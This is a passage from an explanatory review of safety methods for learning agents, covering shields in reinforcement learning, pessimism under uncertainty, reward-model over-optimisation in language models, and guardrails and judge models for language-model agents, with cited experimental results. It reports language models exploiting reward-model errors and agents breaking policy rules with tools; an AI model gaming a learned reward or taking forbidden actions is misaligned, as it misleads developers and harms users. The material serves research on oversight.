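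In the larger grid world, with the moving opponent, reward also depended on how the agent learned from its shield. Only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action, or that were penalised for blocked actions, settled on a worse path. The shield permitted the best path in every case, so these agents lost reward because they did not learn it.

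Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that their shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every domain. However, their tasks suited the method. The dangers were few and easy to describe, and the grid-world shields used an exact model, which made them very unlikely to block safe actions.

Later studies have mostly found the same. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged five runs for each setting. Its shielded agents crossed a slippery area next to lava and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In another task, where an adversary hunts the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape.

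The effect of a shield depends on how much it blocks. Carr and colleagues tested shields on six tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one of them, Evade, the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and the shield barely improved the results. It seldom blocked an action, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good alternative or would have been very unlikely to collide anyway. Random moves also rarely led to the door, in about 1 per cent of episodes without a shield and 8 per cent with one, so even the shielded agent waited a long time for its first rewards.

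### When a shield loses reward

A shield that allows no risk blocks even risky actions that would usually succeed. In Carr and colleagues' Refuel task, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel, and its movements are partly unpredictable. When the next move could leave the rover too far from a station, the shield makes it go back and refuel. The rover may therefore need several attempts before its movements turn out well enough to reach the goal.

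This does little harm if the rover has plenty of time. In very short episodes, however, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded rover took the risk and often got there in under 13 steps, though it sometimes ran out of fuel. The unshielded rover's advantage faded as episodes got longer. A delivery company with tight deadlines would therefore lose more from such a shield than one whose customers can wait.

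*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a simpler example. An agent chooses between two actions, a₀ and a₁, and its expected harm must not exceed 0.5 units. The best policy within this limit takes each action with probability one half, and its return and expected harm are both 0.5. A classic shield blocks a₀.

For an equal mix to earn 0.5, the returns of the two actions must add up to 1, and so must their harms. The simplest figures that fit are a return of 1 and a harm of 1 for a₀, and zero for both with a₁:

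return of the mix = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

harm of the mix = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

With these figures, the shielded agent always takes a₁ and its return is 0, so it loses everything it could have earned within the budget. If a₁ earned something, the shielded agent would get that amount, which would still be less than 0.5.

The shield loses reward here because it enforces a stricter rule than the budget does. This isn't over-blocking in the earlier sense, since a₀ is harmful. Whether the stricter rule is worth the lost reward depends on how serious the harm is. The depot might accept an average of half a scratched parcel per shift, but it would want a shield if a₀ meant driving into a worker.

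ProSh, a method from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, tries to combine the two approaches. It tracks how much expected harm the agent may still cause. When the agent's preferred mix of actions would exceed that limit, ProSh mixes in the safest known action just often enough to stay within it. In the example, it would let the agent take a₀ half the time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds each. On a running task with a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the harm limit throughout, and none of the five other methods clearly earned more reward. On two tasks where an agent travels to a goal among hazards, two of the other methods earned more reward than ProSh but still exceeded the harm limit late in training. The only method that was always safe on those tasks earned almost no reward.

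### Removing the shield after training

A developer might use a shield only in training and ship the agent without it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that engineers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. But an agent that has never experienced the consequences of a dangerous action may not have learned to avoid it.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each player steers a snake and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the opponent. At every crossing, the shield estimates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision over the next several moves, assuming the agent plays as safely as possible from then on. It blocks corridors whose risk is above a threshold. If all of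 them are above it, the shield allows the safest.

The researchers trained four versions of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks. One had no shield. Another had a strict shield, with a threshold of 1 per cent, that blocked actions without affecting the agent's reward. The other two had shields with thresholds of 1 per cent and 50 per cent, and lost 100 points for every blocked action. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

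| How the agent was trained | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield, with feedback | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Permissive shield, with feedback | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the small differences in wins could be due to chance. Without it, the agent that had trained behind a shield without feedback won 172 fewer games than the agent that had trained without a shield, and it collided more often. The gap in wins is far too large to come from luck in the games, although another training run might have produced a somewhat larger or smaller one.

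All three shielded agents had earned more reward than the unshielded agent during training. A developer choosing by training scores alone would have picked the wrong agent to run without a shield.

Könighofer and colleagues explain that blocking an action spares the agent the bad outcome but also keeps the agent from learning about it. Since the agent never receives a negative reward for the action, the action can look like a safe alternative and become part of the final policy. When a shield acts after the agent and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent may even credit the unsafe action with the safe action's reward. Alshiekh and colleagues allow for this in one version of their method, and say that the shield must then stay on after training.

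The depot robot could develop the same problem. If an automatic brake always stops it in front of people, nothing in training teaches it to slow down, and its network may go on sending full-speed commands whenever someone is in the way. Staff would discover this only after disconnecting the brake.

Penalising the agent for blocked actions recovered 78 of the 172 lost wins with the strict shield and 43 with the permissive one. In a second experiment, with a more cautious agent, penalties from the strict shield substantially reduced collisions after the shield was removed, but penalties from the permissive one did not. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the timing of the penalties makes them hard to learn from. A shield penalises an action that might lead to a collision several moves later, whereas the penalty for a crash applies to the move that caused it.

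These results give developers a reason to keep a shield that an agent has trained with. The agent trained without feedback won 23 per cent fewer games once its shield was off. This reason applies only to developers who used the shield in training, since an agent trained without one from the start won just 5 per cent fewer games unshielded. It also depends on the game, because a collision in Snake harms the agent's own score. If a shield protects only bystanders, removing it could increase both the agent's score and the harm it does.

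Carr and colleagues report more encouraging results, but they let their agents keep learning after removing the shield. They trained the agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it less and less often. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
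| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Here, agents that had started behind a shield were safer after it was removed than agents that had never had one. Two differences from the Snake experiment probably explain this. Carr and colleagues' agents could learn from their own mistakes once the shield was off, while Könighofer and colleagues tested theirs without further training. The unshielded agents were also much weaker in Carr and colleagues' tasks, where rewards were rare and many of these agents never learned the task, whereas the unshielded Snake agent had learned to play well.

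A developer who wants to remove a shield would therefore do better to phase it out during training than to disconnect it from a finished agent. However, only agents that kept the shield had no violations. Switching it off suddenly while the agents were still learning led to 1,867 violations. Phasing it out gradually led to 27, partly because the shield still intervened some of the time during that phase.

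### When shielding makes training cheaper

Faster learning is worth most when accidents during training are serious. The Snake agent that trained without a shield learned from its crashes, but a company that trains a robot in a real yard can't let it collide with people thousands of times. Without a shield, the company may have to train the robot less, or somewhere unlike the yard, so a shield could improve the finished robot as well as protect the workers.

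The engineers also need to know the hazards in advance, since a shield prevents only what its rule forbids. The rule for the water tank covers overflowing and running dry, but the shield would do nothing if the agent let the water get dangerously hot. A few sentences can describe most of the ways a valve or a submarine can fail. Writing such a rule for an agent that handles email is much harder, which is a problem for guardrails on software agents.

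The shield also needs an accurate model. If engineers don't know the environment well enough to write one, they can have a program learn it from data, but the shield then restricts the exploration that would supply that data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds this setting particularly challenging because it forces a trade-off between safety and exploration. If a new shield blocks everything unfamiliar, the agent may never collect the data that would show the shield is blocking too much.

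ProSh needs no model because it learns to estimate harm directly, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the estimate is never wrong by more than Δ, and later harm is discounted by a factor of γ per step, the agent's expected harm exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set γ to 0.995 in their experiments, so an error of 0.01 would allow up to 2 × 0.01/0.005 = 4 units of harm above the budget. The actual excess may be much smaller, and ProSh caused little harm even early in training, but the guarantee is weakest at the start, when the estimate is still poor.

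Computing a shield also takes time. Alshiekh and colleagues' programs needed about two seconds or less for the grid worlds, the car and the tank. For larger environments, Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield while the agent is on its way to its next decision. In Snake, looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds. A warehouse robot travelling down a long corridor can wait that long, but a car in traffic usually can't and would need a shield that is computed in advance or looks fewer steps ahead.

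## Pessimism: the price and the benefit of distrusting uncertain plans

Harm limits and shields work only if someone defines the harm in advance. Pessimism instead restrains an agent more when it has less data, by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value of each plan. For agents trained on fixed data, a moderate penalty usually raises the return, but one that is too large can leave a robot standing still. The higher return gives developers a reason other than safety to keep a moderate penalty.

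### Two routes and one penalty

Suppose the depot robot can take two routes to the vans, and each trip earns a score. Route A has averaged 0.60 over 400 trips, and route B has averaged 0.80 over 4 trips (the figures are invented). A simple penalty divides a constant b by the square root of the number of trips n:

score = average − b/√n

The typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the penalty does too. If the scores of single trips have a standard deviation of 0.5, then b = 0.5 subtracts one standard error from each average.

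| b | Score of A | Score of B | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.55 | A |

The robot switches to A once b exceeds about 0.44. Whether this helps depends on B's true value. Suppose A is worth 0.60, as estimated from the data. If B is worth 0.75, a robot that stays on A loses 0.15 on every trip. If B is worth 0.40 and its first four trips were lucky, the robot gains 0.20 on every trip by staying on A. If these are the only two possibilities, A is the better choice when the probability that B is worth 0.40, given the data, is above 0.15/(0.15 + 0.20), or about 43 per cent.

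### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, such as a year of driving logs, and can't try anything new until training is over. An agent that chooses the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to choose one it has overestimated, as with the ten routes in the first section. Fixed data make this worse, because the options with the fewest trials have the largest errors. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) points out that an agent may choose an action only because the data contain so few examples of it.

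Some actions may not appear in the data at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a neural network can give such an action a high value more or less by accident. An agent that could try the action would soon correct the error, but an offline agent cannot. It also uses the inflated value to estimate the value of earlier steps, so the error spreads.

The two-route example shows how much a penalty helps. The table gives the chance that the robot chooses route B across many hypothetical depots, each with its own four trips on B, assuming that A's average of 0.60 is exact and that errors are normally distributed.

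| b | B is really worth 0.40 | B is really worth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 38% |

The penalty prevents most of the bad choices, but also many good ones. If B is equally likely to be worth 0.40 or 0.75, the penalty with b = 0.5 raises the robot's average loss from 0.042 to 0.051 per trip.

Pessimism helps more when there are many unfamiliar options and most of them are bad. With ten unfamiliar routes, each tried four times and each really worth 0.40, a robot without a penalty leaves route A for a worse one 91 per cent of the time. Setting b = 0.5 lowers this to 37 per cent. Pessimism usually helps real agents because they choose between far more than ten plans, and a plan unlike anything in the data is often a poor one.

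### What the theory guarantees

A short proof shows what the penalty achieves. Let μ(a) be the true value of option a, m(a) its average in the data and Γ(a) its penalty. Suppose the penalties are large enough that no average is wrong by more than its penalty. The pessimistic agent chooses the option â with the highest m − Γ, so for any other option a,

μ(â) ≥ m(â) − Γ(â) ≥ m(a) − Γ(a) ≥ μ(a) − 2Γ(a)

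The agent therefore falls short of any option a by at most 2Γ(a), twice that option's penalty. An agent that chooses the option with the highest average can fall short by Γ(a) + Γ(â), where â, the option it chose, may have hardly any data and a huge error. Pessimism replaces Γ(â) with a second Γ(a), so the bound on how far the agent falls short of the best option depends only on that option's uncertainty.

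Jin, Yang and Wang prove the same result for agents that take many steps. With high probability, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would follow, so poor data about the rest of the environment don't weaken this guarantee. They also prove that, for a class of problems with a simple linear structure, no other method can do much better in the worst case.

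Later theory clarifies when pessimism helps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes how methods without pessimism need data that cover every policy they might consider, while a pessimistic method can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) adds that when the data cover everything, choosing the highest plain estimate already achieves the best possible worst-case rate. This is consistent with the proof above, where the two limits on the loss are equal if all the penalties are equal.

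The guarantee doesn't help with good options that the data leave out. *On the Statistical Complexity* gives the example of a mediocre doctor who always uses the same treatment for a certain kind of patient. However many records a hospital keeps, an agent trained on them may never learn that another treatment works better.

The guarantee also requires a large enough penalty. If route B is really worth 0.40, its average of 0.80 is 0.40 too high, but b = 0.5 gives it a penalty of only 0.25. The robot still chooses the right route, but the guarantee no longer applies. Covering an error that large requires b = 0.8, which would also make the robot reject many good routes.

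A better measure of uncertainty can reduce this loss. A penalty based only on the number of trials treats every option as equally unpredictable, so it is too large for options whose results hardly vary and, like a crude shield, rules out good options unnecessarily. *On the Statistical Complexity* describes a penalty that also uses the variance of the results. In a fully predictable environment, this penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, so the agent needs far fewer trials before it can trust a new option.

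### What happens when researchers vary the penalty

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, tested pessimism in LOOP, a planner that uses several neural networks trained on the same data to predict the results of an action. To score a plan, LOOP averages the returns the networks predict and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of those returns. The networks tend to disagree more where they have less data, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty.

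The penalty raised the score from 78.56 to 85.83, or 9 per cent, on recordings of a half-trained, one-legged hopping robot. Sikchi and colleagues ran 24 such comparisons across twelve datasets and two underlying learning methods. The penalty raised the score in 19 of them, though by less than 5 per cent in 12 of those 19. In the other five, the best penalty was zero.

These results make pessimism look better than it is. Sikchi and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on each dataset and reported the best result. Since zero was one of the choices, the reported score could never be lower than the score without a penalty, and picking the best of four noisy results tends to select a lucky one. The comparison can't show how much an excessive penalty would lower the score.

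In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) show the effect of varying the penalty for uncertainty. They trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside a model trained on recorded data to predict the robot's movements. Five networks made the predictions, and the researchers subtracted λ times the variance between those predictions from the reward. They then tested each policy outside the learned model.

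- **λ of 0.5 or less.** The policy earned high rewards in the learned model by exploiting its errors. Outside the model, the robot collided with things or couldn't walk at all.
- **λ of 1.** The robot walked well, and its results matched what the model had predicted much more closely.
- **λ of 2 or more.** The robot stood still or made small, useless movements, and earned little reward.

The two failures occur at penalty settings that differ by only a factor of four. Li and colleagues say that the penalty needs careful tuning and may need different settings for different tasks. In their comparison with methods that have no penalty, the lack of one did less damage when a robot arm had to reach for a target and the data covered the task well than in walking tasks, where it led to falls and collisions.

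A penalty based on counts, like the one for the two routes, can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) reports tests of such a penalty with multipliers from 0 to 2. In simple grid worlds where every move has a predictable result, the agent found the best policy with every multiplier. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice, the best multiplier was 0.1, and high multipliers made the policy worse than moving at random. The data came from random moves, which rarely reached the goal, so the penalty outweighed the few successes.

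Other studies find a wider range of workable penalties. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports good performance over a broad range and worse performance at the extremes. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a high penalty noticeably reduced performance on two running tasks but made little difference on a navigation task.

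The benefit also shrinks as data accumulate. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compares agents with and without a penalty on datasets of five sizes, in a task where the data contain few examples of one action. On the smallest dataset, the agent chose this action 49 per cent of the time without a penalty and 23 per cent with one. On the largest, the figures were 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The penalty raised return by an average of 0.053 on the smallest dataset and 0.004 on the largest.

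Engineers can also apply pessimism to predictions of harm. Sikchi and colleagues built a version of LOOP that accepts a plan only if the highest harm predicted by any of its networks is within a set limit. On two navigation tasks, it earned more reward than three constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, and learned much faster. Some of this advantage probably comes from planning with a learned model, which the three methods don't do.

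### Agents that keep learning

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can find out whether an unfamiliar option is good only by trying it. With b = 0.5, the depot robot scores route B at 0.55 and route A at 0.575, so it never takes B. One more trip on B at 0.80 would raise B's score to 0.576, just above A's. If B is really worth 0.75, the robot loses 0.15 per trip indefinitely.

Agents that learn by trial and error often add a bonus for uncertainty instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this optimism and explains that it sends the agent to unfamiliar places to collect data. If the robot adds b/√n instead of subtracting it, B scores 1.05 and A scores 0.625, so the robot takes B. If every further trip then scores 0.40, B's score falls to A's after twelve trips, and the robot has lost 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 points compared with taking A. If B is instead worth 0.75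 per trip, the robot gains 2.4 points over A in 16 trips and keeps gaining afterwards.

If a bad trip is only slow, optimism therefore seems clearly better. But if B is bad because people walk there, the robot may hit several of them during those twelve trips.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), propose letting a pessimistic agent learn from a mentor, which could be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Their agent considers a set of possible models of the world and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. A larger set makes it more pessimistic. At any step, the agent can hand control to the mentor and learn from what happens.

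Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it hands over control falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before, even if its designers never listed them. Both results rely on assumptions about the models the agent considers, and the agent is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run.

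Matching the mentor's performance may not be enough for a company whose competitors want to do better. The agent can improve on its mentor by better combining what it has seen, but it has little reason to try a strategy that the mentor never uses. If no driver has ever taken the best route through the yard, a rival's optimistic robot may find it while the pessimistic one does not. The company also has to keep paying for the mentor's time, although the agent needs less of it as it learns.

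### Learned rewards in language models

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes errors, the language model can learn to produce answers that score well but that people dislike, which is called over-optimisation.

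The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving an answer y and π(y) is the trained model's, training maximises the average of

r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where r(y) is the learned reward and β sets the size of the penalty. This penalty measures unfamiliarity and not uncertainty as such, but the two are related, since the reward model is more likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. The best policy under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

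Suppose the starting model gives three kinds of answer (again with invented figures). Ordinary answers make up 89.9 per cent and are worth 1 point. Excellent answers make up 10 per cent and are worth 2. The remaining 0.1 per cent are gimmicks worth nothing, but the reward model gives them 5 points. It scores the other answers correctly.

| Penalty β | Share of gimmicks | Average learned reward | Average true value |
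|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 64.5% | 3.74 | 0.51 |

Lowering the penalty from 2 to 1 improves the answers, because more of them are excellent. Lowering it to 0.5 ruins them, but the learned reward more than doubles, so a developer who looked only at that reward would think this model was the best.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, its score from the large one rose and then fell. Penalising departure from the starting model did not improve the large reward model's score for the same amount of departure, so the penalty worked much like stopping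 training early.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a penalty closer to LOOP's. They trained several reward models and either used the lowest score or lowered the average score according to how much the scores differed. Both methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the starting model prevented it without lowering performance in their tests. However, these methods won't discourage a gimmick that all the reward models overrate, because differences between scores only reveal errors that the models don't share.

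### Why developers lower the penalty, and when it backfires

A developer who wants a higher score has good reason to try a lower penalty, because many agents start with one that is too high and become more capable when it is reduced. A new agent may need a large penalty because it has little data, but after a year in the depot it may do almost as well without one. However, a penalty such as b/√n already shrinks as data arrive, so the developer can often get most of this gain without changing b.

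Lowering the penalty backfires when the developer judges the result by estimates. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the policies with small penalties did well in the learned model but failed outside it. The developer needs a test that doesn't depend on the learned model, but for a real robot, that means running policies that may crash it.

The test also has to include unfamiliar situations. Suppose a company tests its robot only in yards that closely resemble the training data. The penalty will hardly affect those results, so the company may conclude that the penalty is safe to remove. The robot could then fail at a customer's depot with a different layout, where the penalty would have made it choose a more familiar route.

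A developer who tests properly would choose the penalty that gives the highest real return, and in most of Sikchi and colleagues' comparisons that penalty was above zero. Competition alone would not push the developer to lower it, because a rival with a smaller penalty would have a worse agent.

But the penalty that is best for performance may be too small for safety. On performance alone, the robot in the two-route example should avoid B if the chance that it is bad is above 43 per cent. If a bad route also endangers workers, with an expected harm equivalent to 1 point per trip, taking it loses 1.20 points instead of 0.20. The robot should then avoid B if the chance is above 0.15/(0.15 + 1.20), or about 11 per cent. A developer who doesn't pay for injuries has no commercial reason to avoid B when the chance is between 11 and 43 per cent.

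## Guardrails on language-model agents: safety gained and tasks lost

Language-model agents change bookings, edit code and update medical records, and developers use guardrails to restrict what they do. In tests from 2026, simple rules on tool calls prevented many violations without reducing the number of tasks that agents completed. Guardrails that rely on a second model had much more varied results. Some made agents safer with little loss of completed tasks, while others stopped agents from completing many legitimate tasks or had almost no effect. In most of these tests, researchers evaluated guardrails they had built themselves.

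### Where the constraints sit

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket. The agent does this by sending a tool call to the booking system, and several kinds of constraint can block the call.

Trained refusals act earliest. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, so it may never propose the call. The airline can also state its rules in the prompt, the text given to the model before it starts work. In both cases compliance depends on the model itself, so violations become less likely but remain possible.

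A written rule on tool calls works like a shield, outside the model. Ordinary program code checks each call and rejects any that breaks the rule. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call this a symbolic guardrail in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. One of their examples is a check that the person cancelling a ticket owns it.

A judge model is a second neural network that reads an agent's proposed action, often together with the steps before it, and allows or blocks it. It can perform checks that are hard to write as code, such as whether the agent has made something up. But it can also allow a harmful action or block a harmless one.

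With human approval, the program shows the customer what will happen and waits for confirmation before the ticket is cancelled. Ordinary code can trigger this request even if the agent fails to ask.

Hong and colleagues examined how much of this work simple code can do. They collected 126 safety and security requirements for three agents: an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of them (74 per cent), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. The rest concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or judgement. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably recognise every way of asking. They suggest a cruder rule that keeps the compensation tool locked until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation".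 Code can enforce that rule, but it over-blocks because customers who ask in other words get no compensation.

Rules like these suit agents with narrow jobs. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent safety and found only seven with requirements precise enough to check. Five of these set rules for an agent's work in general, all for agents with a fixed range of tasks. An agent that can browse the web and run any program needs rules for far more situations, so its developers usually rely more on training and judge models.

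### What counts as a cost

Researchers measure an agent's usefulness, or utility, in different ways. Hong and colleagues count the share of tasks the agent completes at the first attempt. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts only harmless tasks. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) counts a task as a success only if the agent finishes it without breaking a safety condition. The choice of measure can change the result. If a guardrail stops an agent that would have finished a task by deleting the wrong files, the overall completion rate falls, but the rate of safe completion stays the same.

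Guardrails also impose different kinds of cost:

- **Refusals.** An agent that refuses a request may abandon harmless parts of the task as well.
- **Blocked steps.** A blocked step costs less if the agent can find another way to finish, so much depends on whether the guardrail explains the problem and allows another try.
- **Delay.** Lin and colleagues timed a judge called SafePred at between 7 and 19 seconds per check, and their own DreamGuard at about 0.025 seconds. The coding agent that Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tested made about 22 tool calls in a 93-second run. At 8 seconds per check, a judge would add nearly three minutes to such a run, while DreamGuard would add about half a second.
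- **Approval requests.** These use a person's time, which task scores usually leave out. In Hong and colleagues' tests, a language model played the user, so a request for confirmation took up nobody's attention. A real customer might have put the phone down.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a guardrail wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 20 per cent of harmless 22-step runs.

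### Rules that raised completion

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran the same agents with and without their rules. The agents had the full policy in their prompts in both cases. The table shows how often agents broke a rule that the guardrail would have enforced, and how many tasks they completed.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Broke a rule, no guardrail | Completed, no guardrail | Completed, with guardrail |
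|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Completion rose in every row. The increases for the in-car and medical assistants are unlikely to be due to chance, but those for the airline agent could be. With GPT-5, the airline agent completed only one more task out of 50.

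With the guardrail on, no run broke an enforced rule, because the guardrail rejects every call that would count as a violation. This result doesn't show that the agents were safe in other ways, such as by meeting the 26 per cent of requirements that code can't enforce.

Hong and colleagues read the agents' runs and suggest why completion was higher with a guardrail. An agent without a guardrail can take a forbidden action and finish with the wrong result, while an agent with one receives an error message identifying the rule it broke and the reason, and can then try something else. Shields sometimes raise an agent's score for a similar reason.

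The airline tasks may also favour the guardrail. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An agent that grants the refund presumably fails the task, so blocking it helps the agent's score. This can't explain the gain on medical records, where none of the 300 tasks gave the agent a reason to break a rule.

The medical result, however, depends on which agent the guarded one is compared with. Both agents in the table have the same eight specialised tools. A third agent, with two general-purpose tools and no guardrail, completed 64 per cent of the tasks, only 3 points fewer than the guarded agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The third agent broke rules in 39 per cent of runs, more often than the guarded agent. A hospital that switched from the general-purpose tools to the guarded agent could expect a large gain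 in safety, but shouldn't count on completing more tasks.

Writing these rules also took some expertise. Hong and colleagues implemented only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements. Of the other 11, one was already built into the benchmark and ten needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as which dosage units suit which drugs.

### Judges that differ widely in what they lose

A comparison by Lin and colleagues suggests that losing more tasks doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. They built DreamGuard, a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has done. Before each action, it predicts the state that would follow and uses that prediction to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for risk built up over several steps. It stops the agent if either the immediate danger or the combined risk is too high.

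DreamGuard sets its thresholds for whole runs, which prevents small errors from adding up unnoticed. It scores every step of n recorded safe runs and sorts the highest score from each run in ascending order. Designers who accept interrupting a share α of safe runs set the threshold to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 safe runs and α = 0.05, that is the 95th score, so the guardrail should interrupt about 5 per cent of similar runs.

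Lin and colleagues tested eight versions of an agent based on GPT-5.1, one without a guardrail and seven with different ones. Each version faced 100 cases with simulated tools, 48 unsafe and 52 harmless. The researchers report percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of cases.

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless cases completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
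| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

With SafePred, the agent completed 14 fewer harmless tasks than it did without a guardrail. This was the largest loss for any guardrail, yet five others were safer. DreamGuard was the safest and lost only two tasks, though it still failed in 13 of the 48 unsafe cases. SafePred's losses were mostly due to over-blocking, since other guardrails prevented more harm while losing fewer tasks.

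DreamGuard's lead is less certain because it handled only three more unsafe cases safely than TS-Guard, and its builders ran the test and used a language model to judge the results. They used the published settings for rival guardrails where available.

A guardrail can also interrupt a much larger share of safe runs in one setting than in another, even with the same thresholds. DreamGuard raised a false alarm in 3.7 per cent of the safe runs it hadn't seen from the recorded dataset that Lin and colleagues used to train and calibrate it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark from another team, it raised one in 29.4 per cent of safe runs. A company would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own tasks, and the guardrail might need recalibrating for each new customer.

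Nearly half of the cases in this test are unsafe, but most commercial agents probably face a far smaller share. Suppose one request in a thousand is unsafe and DreamGuard performs as it did in the test. In 100,000 requests, it would prevent harm in about 54 of the 100 unsafe cases and lose about 3,800 harmless tasks, or 71 for every unsafe case it prevents. SafePred would lose almost 1,200 for every unsafe case it prevents. The DreamGuard figure is very rough because it rests on a difference of two tasks, which could be due to chance. But it shows that a guardrail with a small loss on a benchmark could still lose too many tasks to be worthwhile in ordinary use, unless each unsafe case does a lot of damage.

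### Checking a call and rewriting an answer

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) found in *RAIL Guard* that the same product reduced performance by very different amounts depending on whether it checked tool calls or rewrote text. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the product.

Verma and colleagues tested checks on tool calls by running 400 scenarios with each of four models. A check before each call reduced the share of runs with unsafe actions from 10.6 to 7.7 per cent, a 27 per cent reduction. When the agent could also revise its plan after a blocked call, the share fell to 7.1 per cent, which is the 33 per cent reduction they highlight. The extra benefit of letting the agent revise its plan could be due to chance.

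Task completion was 70.2 per cent without a guardrail, 70.8 per cent with the check, and 71.3 per cent with both the check and plan revision. With 1,600 runs in each condition, the difference between any two conditions is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way if the runs are independent, so a small loss remains possible. The level of completion is also unclear because a figure caption in the paper gives it as 34 to 38 per cent, though the paper describes completion as stable in both places.

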